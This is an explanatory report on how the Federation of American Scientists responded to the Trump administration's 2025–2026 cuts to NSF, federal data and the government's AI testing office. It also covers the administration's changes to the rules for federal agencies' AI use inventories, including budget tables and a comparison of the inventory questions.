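# The Federation of American Scientists on federal science and AI institutions under Trump, 2025

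## What FAS is and which federal offices were at stake

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) is a non-partisan, nonprofit science policy organisation in Washington. It publishes proposals and commentary on artificial intelligence (AI), nuclear weapons, climate, federal data and the workings of government. In 2025 the second Trump administration cut staff at the federal science agencies, rewrote the rules for agencies' use of AI, and renamed the government's small AI testing office and changed its mission. In much of what it published in response, FAS argued that a government needs its own technical capacity to oversee AI, meaning the staff, money, data, computing and legal powers to judge technical matters for itself.

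### Origins and leadership

Scientists and engineers from the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, founded the organisation in November 1945 as the Federation of Atomic Scientists. It became the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) early in 1946, according to FAS's *Striving For A Safer World Since 1945*. The founders wanted international control of atomic energy, peaceful uses for it, and freedom for scientists and their research. In *Our History*, FAS credits its early members, nearly 2,500 of them by 1948, with helping to put the nuclear arsenal under civilian control and to create the National Science Foundation (NSF). Congress did not create NSF until 1950, so that credit can only be for earlier campaigning.

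For decades FAS had little money and relied mostly on volunteers; its budget in 1969 was about $7,000. Its present form is recent. Daniel Correa, who had worked on innovation policy in the White House, joined in 2019 to launch the Day One Project, a collection of science policy proposals for whichever party won the next presidential election. He became chief executive in 2021, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Announces Selection of Daniel Correa to Serve as Chief Executive Officer*. He still held the post in October 2026.

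On 14 January 2025, six days before President Trump's second inauguration, the Federation of American Scientists (2025) introduced Jedidah Isler as its first Chief Science Officer. Isler, an astrophysicist, had taught at Dartmouth College and then worked in President Biden's White House science office. Critics could easily use that background to challenge FAS's description of itself as non-partisan. But in March 2026 the Federation of American Scientists (2026) announced that Matt Lira, a former adviser to two Republican House majority leaders, was joining its board.

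### Four kinds of publication

Not everything published on the FAS website or written by its staff should be attributed to FAS itself. The texts fall into four groups, which differ considerably in authorship and tone.

FAS takes positions as an organisation in press releases, letters, congressional testimony and formal comments on proposed rules. For example, FAS and 16 other organisations wrote to the White House in March 2025 about agencies' public lists of their AI uses (Federation of American Scientists, 2025). These documents are usually cooperative in tone. *FAS Comment RE*, which objects to the federal grant rules the White House proposed in 2026, begins by agreeing that the grant system needed renewal.

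Staff blog posts at the Federation of American Scientists carry a byline and can be much blunter. In a November 2026 post, *Gil on the Hill*, staff member Gil Ruiz wrote that science funding had seen "some of the most glaring examples of corruption and political overreach" from the administration.

FAS also publishes policy memos, many of them by people outside its staff. Under the Day One Project's open call, anyone can submit an idea in 350 words or fewer. FAS staff pick the most compelling ideas and work on them with the authors for perhaps 10 to 15 hours over a couple of months. The AI memos most relevant to this subject came from a related fellowship. From January to June 2025, a group of fellows worked on AI safety as part-time affiliates of FAS, in partnership with the Aspen Institute. Stephenson, Langevin and Gerhardt (2025) introduced the results on behalf of FAS in *Policy Ideas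 for a Safer AI Future*, saying they reflected "our fellows' ambition and insight".

One of those memos, the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, proposes enlarging the government's AI testing centre into a body called "CAISI+". A closing line credits it to a fellow. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a separate think tank, also lists the proposal on its own site and links to the FAS version. FAS has sometimes distanced itself from an author more explicitly. It placed a notice above Sullivan's *President Trump and the Middle East*, an older piece by an outside contributor, saying that the opinions were his and not its own. But Correa (2024), in *Renewing the Call for Bold Policy Ideas*, counted both staff and outside contributors among the people behind the Day One memos, so readers have to check the byline to see which kind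 of author wrote a given memo.

FAS staff also write for other outlets. Cole Donovan, an associate director at FAS, co-wrote a fierce attack on the administration's AI strategy in Tech Policy Press. *Trump's AI Strategy Is At War With Itself* (Venkatasubramanian, Samaras and Donovan, 2025) described parts of that strategy as "a frightening power grab". The article mentions Donovan's job at FAS only in the author biography at the end.

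FAS itself did not call the strategy a power grab, and it is imprecise to say that FAS wants a particular budget for CAISI+. A fellow proposed that budget, and FAS thought the proposal worth developing and publishing, which is a weaker endorsement. Because FAS asks officials of both parties for things, it has reason to be polite in its own name, so the mildness of its letters is poor evidence that its staff are content.

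### The policy setting and the four offices

President Biden had organised the government's AI work around an executive order of October 2023. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". Its stated aim, quoted in *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain* (Frazier, 2025), was "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The order required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. It also gave the White House 180 days to write an action plan and its budget office 60 days to revise the rules for agencies' own use of AI.

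The government then asked the public for ideas, setting a deadline of 15 March in its Federal Register notice (2025). More than 10,000 comments came in before the White House released the AI Action Plan on 23 July, according to the House Science Committee's hearing background paper, *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026).

Four offices come up throughout the FAS material:

- **NSF** pays for basic research across most fields, on a budget of roughly $9 billion a year. Its staff decide which proposals from scientists deserve the money. In a law of 2020 Congress directed it to fund AI research and education, and in 2024 it launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers and teachers access to computing and datasets.
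- **The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)**, part of the Commerce Department, works on measurement and technical standards. It wrote the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that use AI. It also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests the most advanced American and foreign models and was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025.
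- **The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)** advises the president and coordinates science policy among the agencies. Its director, Michael Kratsios, led the writing of the AI Action Plan.
- **The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB)** puts together the president's spending proposal, watches how agencies spend, and writes the rules for how they use AI, including what they must disclose in their yearly inventories of AI uses.

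None of the four regulates AI companies. OMB's rules bind federal agencies. NIST and CAISI work with private developers through voluntary guidance and voluntary testing agreements. Frazier points out that NIST mostly carries out policies that others set. "Oversight" in this debate therefore usually means knowing what AI systems can do and advising on it, and rarely the power to stop anything.

### How an administration can shrink or redirect an agency

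The quickest method is to dismiss probationary employees, who have typically been in their posts for less than a year or two and have weaker job protection. Some are experienced, because probation can restart when an employee is promoted or moves between agencies, according to Axios' *Cuts drain federal government of technical expertise*. A court eventually ruled that the mass firings of early 2025 were illegal but did not order reinstatement for many of those fired, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), which runs a science policy news service.

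In a reduction in force, the formal layoff procedure, an agency abolishes positions, ranks the affected staff by criteria such as tenure, veteran status and length of service, and gives notice. Under deferred resignation, an employee agrees to leave on a set date and usually draws full pay without working until then. About 5% of NASA's workforce had taken that offer by late February 2025. None of these three methods needs a vote in Congress, although Congress can forbid layoffs by attaching a condition to a spending law, as it did in November 2025 for a few months.

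AIP puts job losses at federal science agencies in 2025 at about 12% to 30%. More than 10,000 people with doctorates in science, technology, engineering, mathematics or health left federal jobs that year, according to The Daily Beast's *U.S. Government Hit by Exodus of STEM PhDs Under Trump*. Most of them quit or retired rather than being laid off, according to an analysis by the journal *Science* reported by Futurism. At the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the administration ordered only 16% of the 519 such departures. A count of layoffs would therefore miss most of the loss. It is also harder to say how much of the loss the administration caused, since some of these people would have retired in any year.

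Congress has more power than the president over federal spending. The president's budget request has no force until Congress passes appropriations, but it shows an administration's priorities. A single request can propose both shrinking an agency and redirecting its work. AIP reported that one request for NSF would have added money for AI in many research directorates while cutting those directorates by 40% to 75%.

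Withholding money that Congress has already appropriated is more contentious. Under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, the president may ask Congress to cancel funds and may withhold them for up to 45 days of session while Congress considers the request. If Congress does not agree, he must release them. But a delay can have the same effect as a cancellation, because much of the money expires if an agency has not committed it by the end of the fiscal year. In August 2025 the administration timed a request to cancel foreign aid so that the funds would expire while withheld. The Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for Congress, regards this tactic as illegal.

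Changes in guidance can also alter an agency's work, even if its staff and budget stay the same. Within statutory limits, OMB can rewrite its memoranda to agencies, and NIST its voluntary frameworks, without a vote. For example, Congress requires the AI inventories, but OMB decides how much detail they include.

### The argument for technical capacity

No single FAS document sets out the case for capacity in full. Put together from several of them, it runs like this:

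1. Officials cannot oversee AI without technical judgement that is independent of the companies involved.
2. That judgement takes specialists, data, computing and access to the models themselves.
3. A government needs years to assemble these.
4. It can lose them in weeks or months.

If all four hold, a cut made in 2025 limits what any later government can do, even one that strongly wants to oversee AI.

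The first step has wide support. Stephenson and colleagues wrote that many policymakers eager to act on AI safety lacked the time, technical capacity and staff to do so. CNAS (2025), a national security think tank, calls AI risk management "a public problem in private hands". According to AIP, Kratsios has said that how to measure and evaluate models "is still an open scientific question". If he is right, a government needs people who can do research, because it cannot just buy a finished test and run it.

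The fellow behind CAISI+ wants independence from AI companies, arguing that the companies' own reports are no substitute for outside assessment. A memo that FAS published in October 2026, reproduced with the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, concerns independence within government. It objects to a 2026 executive order under which the director of the National Security Agency both helps set the secret threshold for powerful AI models and decides which models meet it. Hiring more experts at the agency would not address this objection.

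Pay is the best-documented obstacle to the second step. New PhDs at AI companies frequently earn twice the pay cap for most government workers, and senior researchers five times the cap or more, according to another Federation of American Scientists memo, *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*. In *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, also blames low pay and slow hiring. Government staff also need access to AI models. The Institute for Progress (IFP) notes that the federal agency responsible for protecting critical infrastructure from cyberattack still lacked access to Anthropic's Mythos model weeks after its release in 2026.

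The third step looks weaker than it sounds. The national laboratory memo estimates that a new contract research centre would take roughly 12 to 18 months to set up, and the CAISI+ plan reaches full capacity some time after 18 months. Both are only plans, and they assume that the money arrives. The October 2026 memo proposes a faster route, which is to use contract research centres that already have cleared staff and secure facilities. Hiring takes longer to speed up. According to Frazier, the White House reported 250 AI hires across the government about a year after Biden's order. He then counts the 497 dismissals planned at NIST as a loss of some 500 AI experts, which is an overstatement because most NIST staff work on other kinds of measurement.

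An older example of the fourth step is the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical matters until Congress stopped funding it in 1995. Rosina Bierbaum, who worked there and later served as vice chair of the board of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), told FAS that the office is "only defunded" and that Congress could vote to revive it. Congress has not done so in the three decades since. This shows how long a loss can last once the political will has gone, but not how long rebuilding takes.

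Frazier anticipates that supporters of the layoffs might say removing cautious staff speeds up AI progress, and answers that NIST does not set the country's AI priorities. The administration cites US Tech Force, a recruitment programme for technologists, as evidence that it is rebuilding capacity. Max Stier, who heads the Partnership for Public Service, told MeriTalk that outsiders who come in for a short time cannot bring lasting improvement.

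Several of these links can be tested by comparing what an office produced before and after it lost staff, checking whether companies gave it their models when it asked, and timing how long replacements took to arrive. It is harder to show that better technical judgement changed a decision, because an administration can employ excellent analysts and ignore them, or tell them what to leave out. When Isler testified to a House subcommittee in June 2026, she asked for more government capacity and for protection of research against political interference (Federation of American Scientists, 2026). The second request matters because the chain leaves out independence, which even a fully staffed office can lose.

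## Research funding, NSF and federal data: what FAS recorded and argued

In the first half of 2025 NSF lost many of its staff, cancelled more than a thousand grants and began to dismantle its management structure. Most of the numbers come from outside FAS. AIP tracked staffing, the Congressional Research Service tracked the budget, and the journal *Science* broke much of the news about the reorganisation. FAS itself counted federal datasets, and it also took positions on withheld research money and grant rules.

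### Staff, grants and divisions

On 18 February 2025 NSF dismissed about a tenth of its workforce. The usual figure is 168 people, but NSF's spokesperson said 170, according to AIP's *The Week of Feb 24, 2025* (2025). Of the 170, 86 were on probation and 84 were "experts", whom NSF hires part-time for a year or less, often for their knowledge of a particular subject. Don Beyer, the Democrat whose district includes NSF's headquarters, wrote that some of the probationary staff had only just been given that status. NSF had applied a two-year probation period to people whose contracts specified one year, which he called unlawful.

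NSF announced new priorities on 18 April, and its director, Sethuraman Panchanathan, resigned six days later. In about a month that spring, NSF cancelled more than 1,400 awards worth over $1 billion in promised funding, according to a May 2025 news report that Picciano reprinted on a City University of New York site. The list was still growing, and by 21 May it included 800 grants from the education directorate and nearly 300 from the social, behavioural and economic sciences, according to the American Educational Research Association's *NSF Continues Grant Terminations*. The cancellations therefore mainly affected science education and had much less to do with AI.

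On 8 May, NSF staff learned that the agency was abolishing all 37 of its divisions, each of which oversees grants in a particular field (Mervis 2025, *NSF faces radical shake-up as officials abolish its 37 divisions*). Eos' *NSF Plans to Abolish Divisions* repeats NSF's explanation that it wanted fewer senior executives and more non-executive posts. According to an internal memo, NSF had room for 143 senior executives and had decided it needed 59.

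The same memo, described in AIP's *The Week of May 12, 2025* (2025), set a target of 70 temporary staff, down from 368. Most are "rotators", scientists who work at NSF for a few years and then usually return to their universities. NSF relies on them to keep up with current research, so they matter to the argument about technical capacity. The 70 remaining posts were to focus on AI, biotechnology, nuclear energy, quantum science and translational science (turning discoveries into uses), so the administration meant to keep some expertise in AI while giving up most of the rest.

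NSF lost more than 30% of its employees in 2025, compared with about 10% for the federal civilian workforce, according to Zhang's (2026) analysis of government personnel data in *Federal Science Workforce Declines Sharply Under Trump*. More than half of those who left NSF took deferred resignation, and only four left through completed layoffs. Few were replaced because of a hiring freeze.

NSF employees were blunter than FAS. In a letter to the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, 149 of them protested what their union, AFGE, called "politically motivated and legally questionable actions".

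### The budget Congress passed and the money NSF spent

For fiscal year 2026, which began on 1 October 2025, the administration asked Congress for $3.9 billion for NSF, 56.9% less than the year before. The request included $655 million for AI research, 3.1% more than in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026). But it would have cut the directorate for computer and information science by 65% and engineering by 75%. AI research draws on both directorates, so the request would have protected AI less than it seemed to. It would also have cut the account that pays for running the agency by a fifth.

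Congress rejected this and gave NSF $8.75 billion, a cut of about 3%. That kept funding near its existing level, but far below the $17.8 billion that Congress had authorised in 2022 for NSF in 2026.

Zhang (2026) noted in *Trump Proposes Deep Research Cuts, New Icebreaker for NSF* that the administration made nearly the same request for fiscal 2027, along with other proposals that Congress had already rejected. NSF would concentrate on AI, quantum science and the Genesis Mission, the administration's programme for using AI in science, and would close its directorate for the social, behavioural and economic sciences.

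| NSF budget, in billions of dollars | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| President's request | 3.9 | 3.96 |
| House committee | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Senate committee | 9.0 | 8.83 |
| Enacted | 8.75 | undecided in late November 2026 |

The Senate committee published its 2027 figure on 12 November 2026, after what *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (McKenzie, 2026) called a long delay. Congress has not yet agreed on a final bill, and a stopgap law funds the government until 11 December. The Senate draft is also the more protective of the two. According to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, the committee uses its report to reject the closure of the social science directorate and to express alarm that the administration dismissed the entire National Science Board, NSF's governing body.

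The same report complains that the administration broke earlier limits on cuts to individual directorates, and cuts in 2026 show why senators were concerned. In June NSF told managers in one unit of its mathematics and physics directorate that their budget for the year was 30% below the 2025 level. A memo told them to "pull back any award recommendations in the queue" and to say nothing to applicants, according to Eos' *NSF Cuts Hundreds of Science Program Budgets*. Hundreds of programmes were cut by 20% to 30% or more, while NSF's overall budget fell by 3%. NSF gave no public reason, but Mervis reported in *NSF Slashes Research Programs to Support New Tech Initiative, Insiders Say* that insiders suspected it wanted the money for a new $1.5 billion initiative to turn research into products.

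By late September, NSF was more than a billion dollars behind on its grants, according to *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds* (Quinn, 2026). It eventually withheld $1.4 billion that Congress had meant for research, about a fifth of its main research budget, according to a New York Times report quoted in *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds* (Political Wire, 2026). For a scientist applying for an ordinary grant in 2026, the cut was probably closer to a fifth than to 3%.

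The 2026 figures are weak evidence that NSF made fewer grants because it no longer had enough staff. An agency that loses 30% of its staff might well process fewer applications, but NSF's leaders also told managers to pull back awards that were already in the queue, which points to a decision from above. The two causes are hard to separate from the outside.

### FAS on funding holds

In *Science & Technology Funding Uncertainty Impacts Regular People, Too*, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) urged the government to release the withheld research money. The statement probably dates from 2026, since it refers to a March 2025 *Nature* survey as last year's. FAS also asked the administration to remove new layers of grant review, arguing that this was consistent with the administration's promise to reduce overheads in science.

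Most of its evidence comes from a survey by the health news site STAT about the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency. Of the laboratories with NIH money, 23% had laid off staff and withdrawn offers to graduate students. Among researchers, 43% had cancelled planned work, 54% had reduced its scope and 53% had advised students to consider opportunities abroad. And 68% said their institutions had added administrative steps for spending and hiring because of federal policy changes.

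A survey like this can show that disruption was common among respondents, but it is much less reliable evidence of how common it was among all researchers, because those who lost money have more reason to reply and FAS gives neither the sample size nor the response rate. Researchers also cancel and shrink projects in ordinary years, so the figures would need a baseline from before 2025. I think the 68% figure is the most useful for FAS's purposes, because researchers see their own paperwork directly and the result goes against the administration's stated aim.

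FAS's evidence that scientists are leaving is mixed. It cites the *Nature* survey for the claim that 75% of American researchers were considering a move overseas, but considering a move takes no effort. Applications from Americans for the European Research Council's Advanced Grants, which require a researcher to set up a team in Europe, rose fourfold. That is better evidence because applying takes work, but FAS gives no starting number, so the number of applicants could still be small.

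### Dearly Departed Datasets

On 31 October 2025 FAS and its partners published a Halloween list of federal data that the government had stopped collecting, altered or withdrawn. The partners were The Impact Project, Public Environmental Data Partners and EssentialData.US, which collects stories about how people benefit from federal data. Data users sent in "obituaries" for what they had lost.

The Federation of American Scientists' *In Remembrance of Dearly Departed Federal Datasets* sorts the cases into three categories:

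- **Terminated datasets** are ones that an agency used to collect regularly and will not collect again. The older figures usually stay online. An example is the food security supplement to the Current Population Survey, which the Department of Agriculture ended.
- **Removed variables** are columns that an agency has taken out of a dataset that otherwise continues. The Office of Personnel Management removed race and ethnicity from its data on the federal workforce.
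- **Discontinued tools** are websites and software that helped people use federal data. The Environmental Protection Agency withdrew EJScreen, a mapping tool that showed which communities bore the most pollution.

FAS reported that most of the data agencies took offline in January 2025 had come back. By its rough count, the truly terminated datasets numbered "perhaps in the dozens", out of hundreds of thousands. Newsday included this finding in its report on the list, along with examples such as the end of a survey of farm hiring and working hours.

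FAS deliberately left out data collected to evaluate a single programme and websites promoting an administration's own policies, because both routinely end. It also had to withdraw one entry, which had reported that a column was missing from the government's inventory of AI uses when the column was still there in a restructured file. The mistake was small, but it shows a weakness of relying on what users notice.

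### Why counts of lost data differ so widely

The Federal Data Terminations Tracker, which grew out of the Halloween list, has a stricter method. The team at dataindex.us, a monitoring project that FAS runs with other groups, checks each reported loss against primary evidence such as an agency notice or a regulatory filing. In the Federation of American Scientists' *How Do We Track Terminations of Federal Data?*, a termination is one of three things:

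1. the documented end of a primary federal data collection, such as a survey that no longer goes out;
2. the end of a product that an agency derived from other data, if people outside government could not easily reproduce it or if it would not serve its purpose without the government's name on it;
3. the removal of substantive elements from a product that continues.

As of July 2026 the tracker listed 28 terminated data products. News reports had often said that 3,000 datasets were gone. That number comes from the counter on data.gov, the government's data catalogue, which dropped by about 3,000 in the administration's first weeks. The counter also changes when agencies reorganise their websites. In early spring 2025 a team at Harvard saw it rise by 6,000 in one month and fall by 2,000 in the next for this reason. It also counts files, so one large survey can appear as hundreds of datasets.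 Groups that rescue data count web pages and reports as well, and they include data that has gone offline even if the agency is still collecting it.

The total number of federal datasets is uncertain, so a percentage of datasets lost would mean very little. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Data We Take for Granted* puts the total at more than 300,000, while another FAS text puts it at well over 500,000.

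FAS's count of 28 terminations seems to cover only the first two parts of its definition. FAS says that hundreds of continuing datasets have lost variables, most often gender identity, sexual orientation, race or ethnicity. These should count as terminations under the third part, which would bring the total into the hundreds, but FAS reports them separately. Its treatment of the Bureau of Economic Analysis is also confusing. FAS gives the bureau's figures for the output of metropolitan areas as an example of a loss that it counts, but later says it does not count them because the bureau had good technical reasons to stop publishing them.

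That second decision addresses what FAS calls the baseline problem. Statistical agencies retire data under every president as industries shrink and methods improve, so a fair count should include only losses beyond the usual. FAS admits this takes judgement. The Department of Agriculture ended its survey of mink farms in August 2025 after years of decline in the industry. FAS counted this as a loss because COVID had spread between mink and people on such farms, though someone else could reasonably leave it out.

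The tracker probably misses some terminations too. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, agencies must consult the public before substantially changing a survey, but they can usually end one without doing so. They typically don't have to notify anyone when they stop providing data from satellites and sensors. This also explains why the Data Rescue Project's *Understanding Federal Data Loss and Future Directions* calls the speed and scope of the losses unprecedented but concludes that most of the cuts were likely legal.

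FAS's larger worry is about data that agencies still publish. In October 2025 it warned that "all federal datasets" were at risk because agencies had lost staff, contracts and scientific advisers. A count of terminations cannot test that claim, because a survey that has lost half its staff may come out late or with less detail and still not be among the 28 counted. The tracker does include one clear case of lost staff ending a dataset. A survey of violence against children finished its pilot, its team was laid off, and it stopped without notice or published results. To support the broader claim, FAS would need to measure delays, response rates and error margins across many datasets.

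### The Data Policy Institute

FAS made this work a permanent programme on 30 June 2026, when it launched the Data Policy Institute under Denice Ross, a former US Chief Data Scientist. The institute monitors changes to federal data, helps data users respond when agencies ask for comments, and develops proposals for a better system. In the longer term, it wants to train government staff who understand both data and policy.

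The Federation of American Scientists (2026) was much more pessimistic when it announced the institute than it had been at Halloween. It described the government's capacity to produce essential data as "greatly diminished" and the loss of data as unprecedented. Most of its examples concerned agencies' behavior, such as giving the public fewer chances to comment and cutting data collections back to the legal minimum. FAS added that rebuilding the old system as it was would be shortsighted, because that system handles questions that cross agencies poorly, such as how AI affects the workforce.

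Ross's experience supports this last point but also complicates the case for federal data. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, she and her colleagues needed to know where residents were returning, but the Census Bureau's yearly estimates were too slow. The best substitute they found was a marketing company's list of addresses that received junk mail. Ross concluded that some data can come only from the federal government, but in this case a private company had the better numbers. Her conclusion holds more clearly for something like the National Law Enforcement Accountability Database, which contained misconduct records from inside federal agencies. Nobody outside government could replace it when the administration shut it down.

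The institute also draws on a network of data specialists who recently left government. FAS had considered where such people might go by May 2025, when an AIP newsletter listed an FAS article on connecting federal talent with regional technology industries. The same newsletter listed a news story in which an FAS staff member told Europeans not to feel guilty about poaching American scientists. That advice is in tension with FAS's later statement on funding, which describes the departure of scientists as one of the main harms.

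### The grant rule and the administration's case

The administration gave several reasons for changing NSF. It wanted to cut climate research, clean energy and what the 2026 request called "low priority areas of science", according to Axios' *Trump budget proposes big cuts to tech and science agencies* (2025). Hiar (2025), in *Trump proposes smallest National Science Foundation budget in decades*, quotes another target, "woke social, behavioral and economic sciences". In its own budget document, NSF argued more mildly that money was tight and should go to partnerships with industry and to work likely to produce economic growth. The administration also said it wanted less bureaucracy, and presented the cut in senior executives as part of that effort.

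The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) agrees with a fair amount of the criticism of merit review, in which outside scientists judge proposals. In its comment on the grant rules that OMB proposed in 2026, FAS wrote that merit review "has calcified to become slow and risk-averse", but objected that the proposed rules would make matters worse.

Under the proposal, political appointees would review every discretionary grant before an agency could issue it, and they could not simply defer to the scientific reviewers. FAS pointed out that this review would add a step to a slow process and would have no deadline, clear standards or appeal. An agency could also end a grant whenever it no longer fitted "Federal agency priorities, or the national interest". The agency would have to give the recipient only a brief summary of its reasons, and the recipient could not appeal. A university that had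 hired staff and enrolled students for a five-year project would risk losing the grant throughout, and FAS expected some researchers to stop applying.

FAS also argued that OMB had skipped a required cost-benefit analysis. Rules need one if their economic effect is at least $100 million a year. FAS applied NIH's estimates of the cost of publishing a paper to NSF's grants and calculated that the ban on publication costs alone would have an effect of $125 million to $185 million a year. The estimate is rough because it depends on NSF and NIH grants leading to similar numbers of papers. But it covers only one provision at one agency, so the whole rule very probably passes the threshold.

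In case OMB went ahead anyway, FAS drafted fallback wording. Appointees would have 30 days to decide, using criteria the agency had published in advance, and would have to explain any refusal in writing. Terminations would require factual findings, 90 days' notice and a right of appeal. FAS called these terms "a floor, not an endorsement", but it explicitly conceded that agencies need not treat the scientists' recommendations as binding.

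Congress has paused the rule until at least 11 December through a stopgap law, which the House passed 370 to 48 on 1 September 2026, according to Kovac in *House passes stopgap bill that pauses changes to federal science grant-making process*. The Senate's 2027 bills would not extend that pause. They would only make it harder for OMB to lower the rates the government pays for universities' overheads, as the Stand Up for Science Foundation noted, and political review of grants could still go ahead.

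## White House AI policy: agency inventories, state laws and the AI Action Plan

The administration changed AI rules more than AI budgets. In its two main public appeals of 2025, FAS defended the detail in agencies' public lists of their AI uses, in March, and states' power to enforce their own AI laws, in June. The harshest criticism came in August, in an article on the AI Action Plan that Cole Donovan of FAS co-wrote.

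### The letter on AI inventories

On 6 March 2025 FAS and 16 other organisations, including Mozilla and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, wrote to OMB's director, Russell Vought, and to Michael Kratsios, then the nominee to lead OSTP. OMB was about to revise its rules for agencies' use of AI. The Federation of American Scientists (2025) asked OMB to keep the yearly AI use case inventories "at their current level of detail".

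The inventories were fairly safe. Trump had created them in December 2020 through Executive Order 13960, and Congress then required them by law in the Advancing American AI Act, part of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2023. The detail in them was easier to lose because it came from a Biden-era memo, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which OMB numbered M-24-10, and the reporting instructions that followed it.

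Those instructions, OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024), required every entry to give the system's purpose, expected benefits, outputs and stage of development. For uses further along in development, agencies also had to describe the training data and report any use of personal information. They had to answer the most questions about "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" uses, including whether they had tested the system in real conditions, whether they told people that AI was involved, and whether people could appeal or ask for a human instead.

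In *AI Accountability Starts with Government Transparency* (2025), Clara Langevin, FAS's AI policy specialist, used the example of a model in the Department of Veterans Affairs' inventory that looks for fraudulent changes to benefit recipients' bank details. She imagined a veteran whose payment stops because the model has flagged a genuine change. She described no real case, but the public could at least learn from the inventory that the model existed.

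FAS wrote the letter to appeal to a Republican White House. It argued that the inventories supported accountability and could show companies what the government wanted to buy. It also quoted a 2020 OMB memo, signed by Vought, on the value of transparency, according to FedScoop's *Agency AI use case inventories must stay, groups tell Trump officials*.

FAS's main evidence was the agencies' disclosures at the end of 2024, which listed more than 1,700 uses of AI, three times as many as the year before. The Department of Homeland Security alone had 158 active uses. It classed 29 as high-risk and documented how it was reducing the risks of 24, according to Langevin (2025) in *The Federation of American Scientists Calls on OMB*. But in *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory*, New America, whose Open Technology Institute signed the letter, found many gaps in the same inventory. In 63% of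 cases, mostly new or retired projects, the department had not stated whether it used personal information. So FAS was partly defending a level of detail that OMB had requested but agencies had not yet provided.

### What OMB kept and dropped

Vought (2025) issued the replacement memo, M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, four weeks after the letter. It rescinded M-24-10 but still required agencies to inventory their AI uses at least once a year and publish the result. The inventory questions came later, in OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), which kept much of the old list of questions.

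| Subject of the question | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose, benefits and outputs | Yes | Yes |
| Training data, personal information, demographic variables | Yes | Yes |
| Impact assessment, independent review, monitoring, appeals (riskier uses) | Yes | Yes |
| Telling people that AI is involved | Yes | No |
| Letting people opt out in favour of a human | Yes | No |
| Reducing worse performance for some demographic groups | Yes | No |
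| Whether the AI can act without direct human involvement | Yes | No, but asks about a fail-safe |
| Feedback | From affected groups | From end users and the public |
| Training for staff who operate the AI | No | Yes |

An agency can still report, in answer to a multiple-choice question, that it monitors a system for harm to civil rights. The old question about demographic groups required the agency to describe in writing what it had done.

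The administration argued that the old rules slowed agencies down. The White House's *Eliminating Barriers for Federal Artificial Intelligence Use and Procurement* (2025) presents using a single "high-impact" category and existing IT approval processes as a way to avoid new layers of approval. Some of the cuts to the inventory fit that aim and deprive the public of little information. OMB stopped asking how long teams had waited for developer tools, and it let agencies report 20 kinds of routine use, such as sorting email, as a group. Other cuts are harder to justify as saving agencies time. Agencies may now delete a discontinued use after listing it as retired once, whereas the 2024 rules required them to keep it on the list. The 2025 guidance also drops a requirement to publish totals for uses that agencies withhold, including those at the Department of Defense.

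The missing questions about notice and opting out reflect a change in agencies' duties. Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*, compared the two memos and found that agencies must still offer appeals in high-impact cases but no longer have to notify people or let them opt out. This weakens the right to appeal, because people who do not know that AI contributed to a decision may see no reason to challenge it.

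Langevin's criticism of waivers is weaker. She wrote that M-25-21 set a more permissive standard by letting an agency waive a safeguard that would create an "unacceptable impediment" to its work, but OMB's 2024 instructions describe the Biden-era waiver in the same words.

### What agencies then reported

In April 2026 OMB published the combined inventory for 2025, which lists 3,611 AI uses at 56 agencies, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). That article reports a 105% increase from the 1,757 uses first announced for 2024. The increase is 69% in Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), which uses a higher 2024 total. Neither figure measures growth in actual use very well. NASA's count, for example, rose from 18 to 425 mainly because the agency began to include research projects, NASA told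 FedScoop in *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

Agencies counted 445 uses as high-impact, or 12% of the total, compared with about 16% for the two Biden-era categories. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a "principal basis" for a decision with significant effects on rights or safety. The Biden memo used the same phrase to define rights-impacting AI, but it also presumed that a listed use was risky if AI would "control or significantly influence" the outcome. Under the new wording, an official can more easily argue that the AI only informs a human decision.

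Brookings matched more than 1,000 AI uses across the two years of agency inventories and found that 175 of those previously flagged as risky, about 85%, were still flagged. Agencies downgraded 32, including nine law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. In more than half of these cases, they said the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Agencies also flagged eight uses that they had not flagged before.

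Unanswered questions in the inventories are a bigger problem than the new category. Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the risk information OMB requires. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden rules, told FedScoop that Veterans Affairs had published less about its safeguards than the year before. That department has nearly half of all high-impact uses. Even complete entries typically have one-sentence descriptions, according to Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (2026).

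The inventories included most of the questions FAS wanted, but agencies answered far fewer of them. FAS's letter probably had little influence on the questions, since the law already required an inventory and an earlier Trump order had created it.

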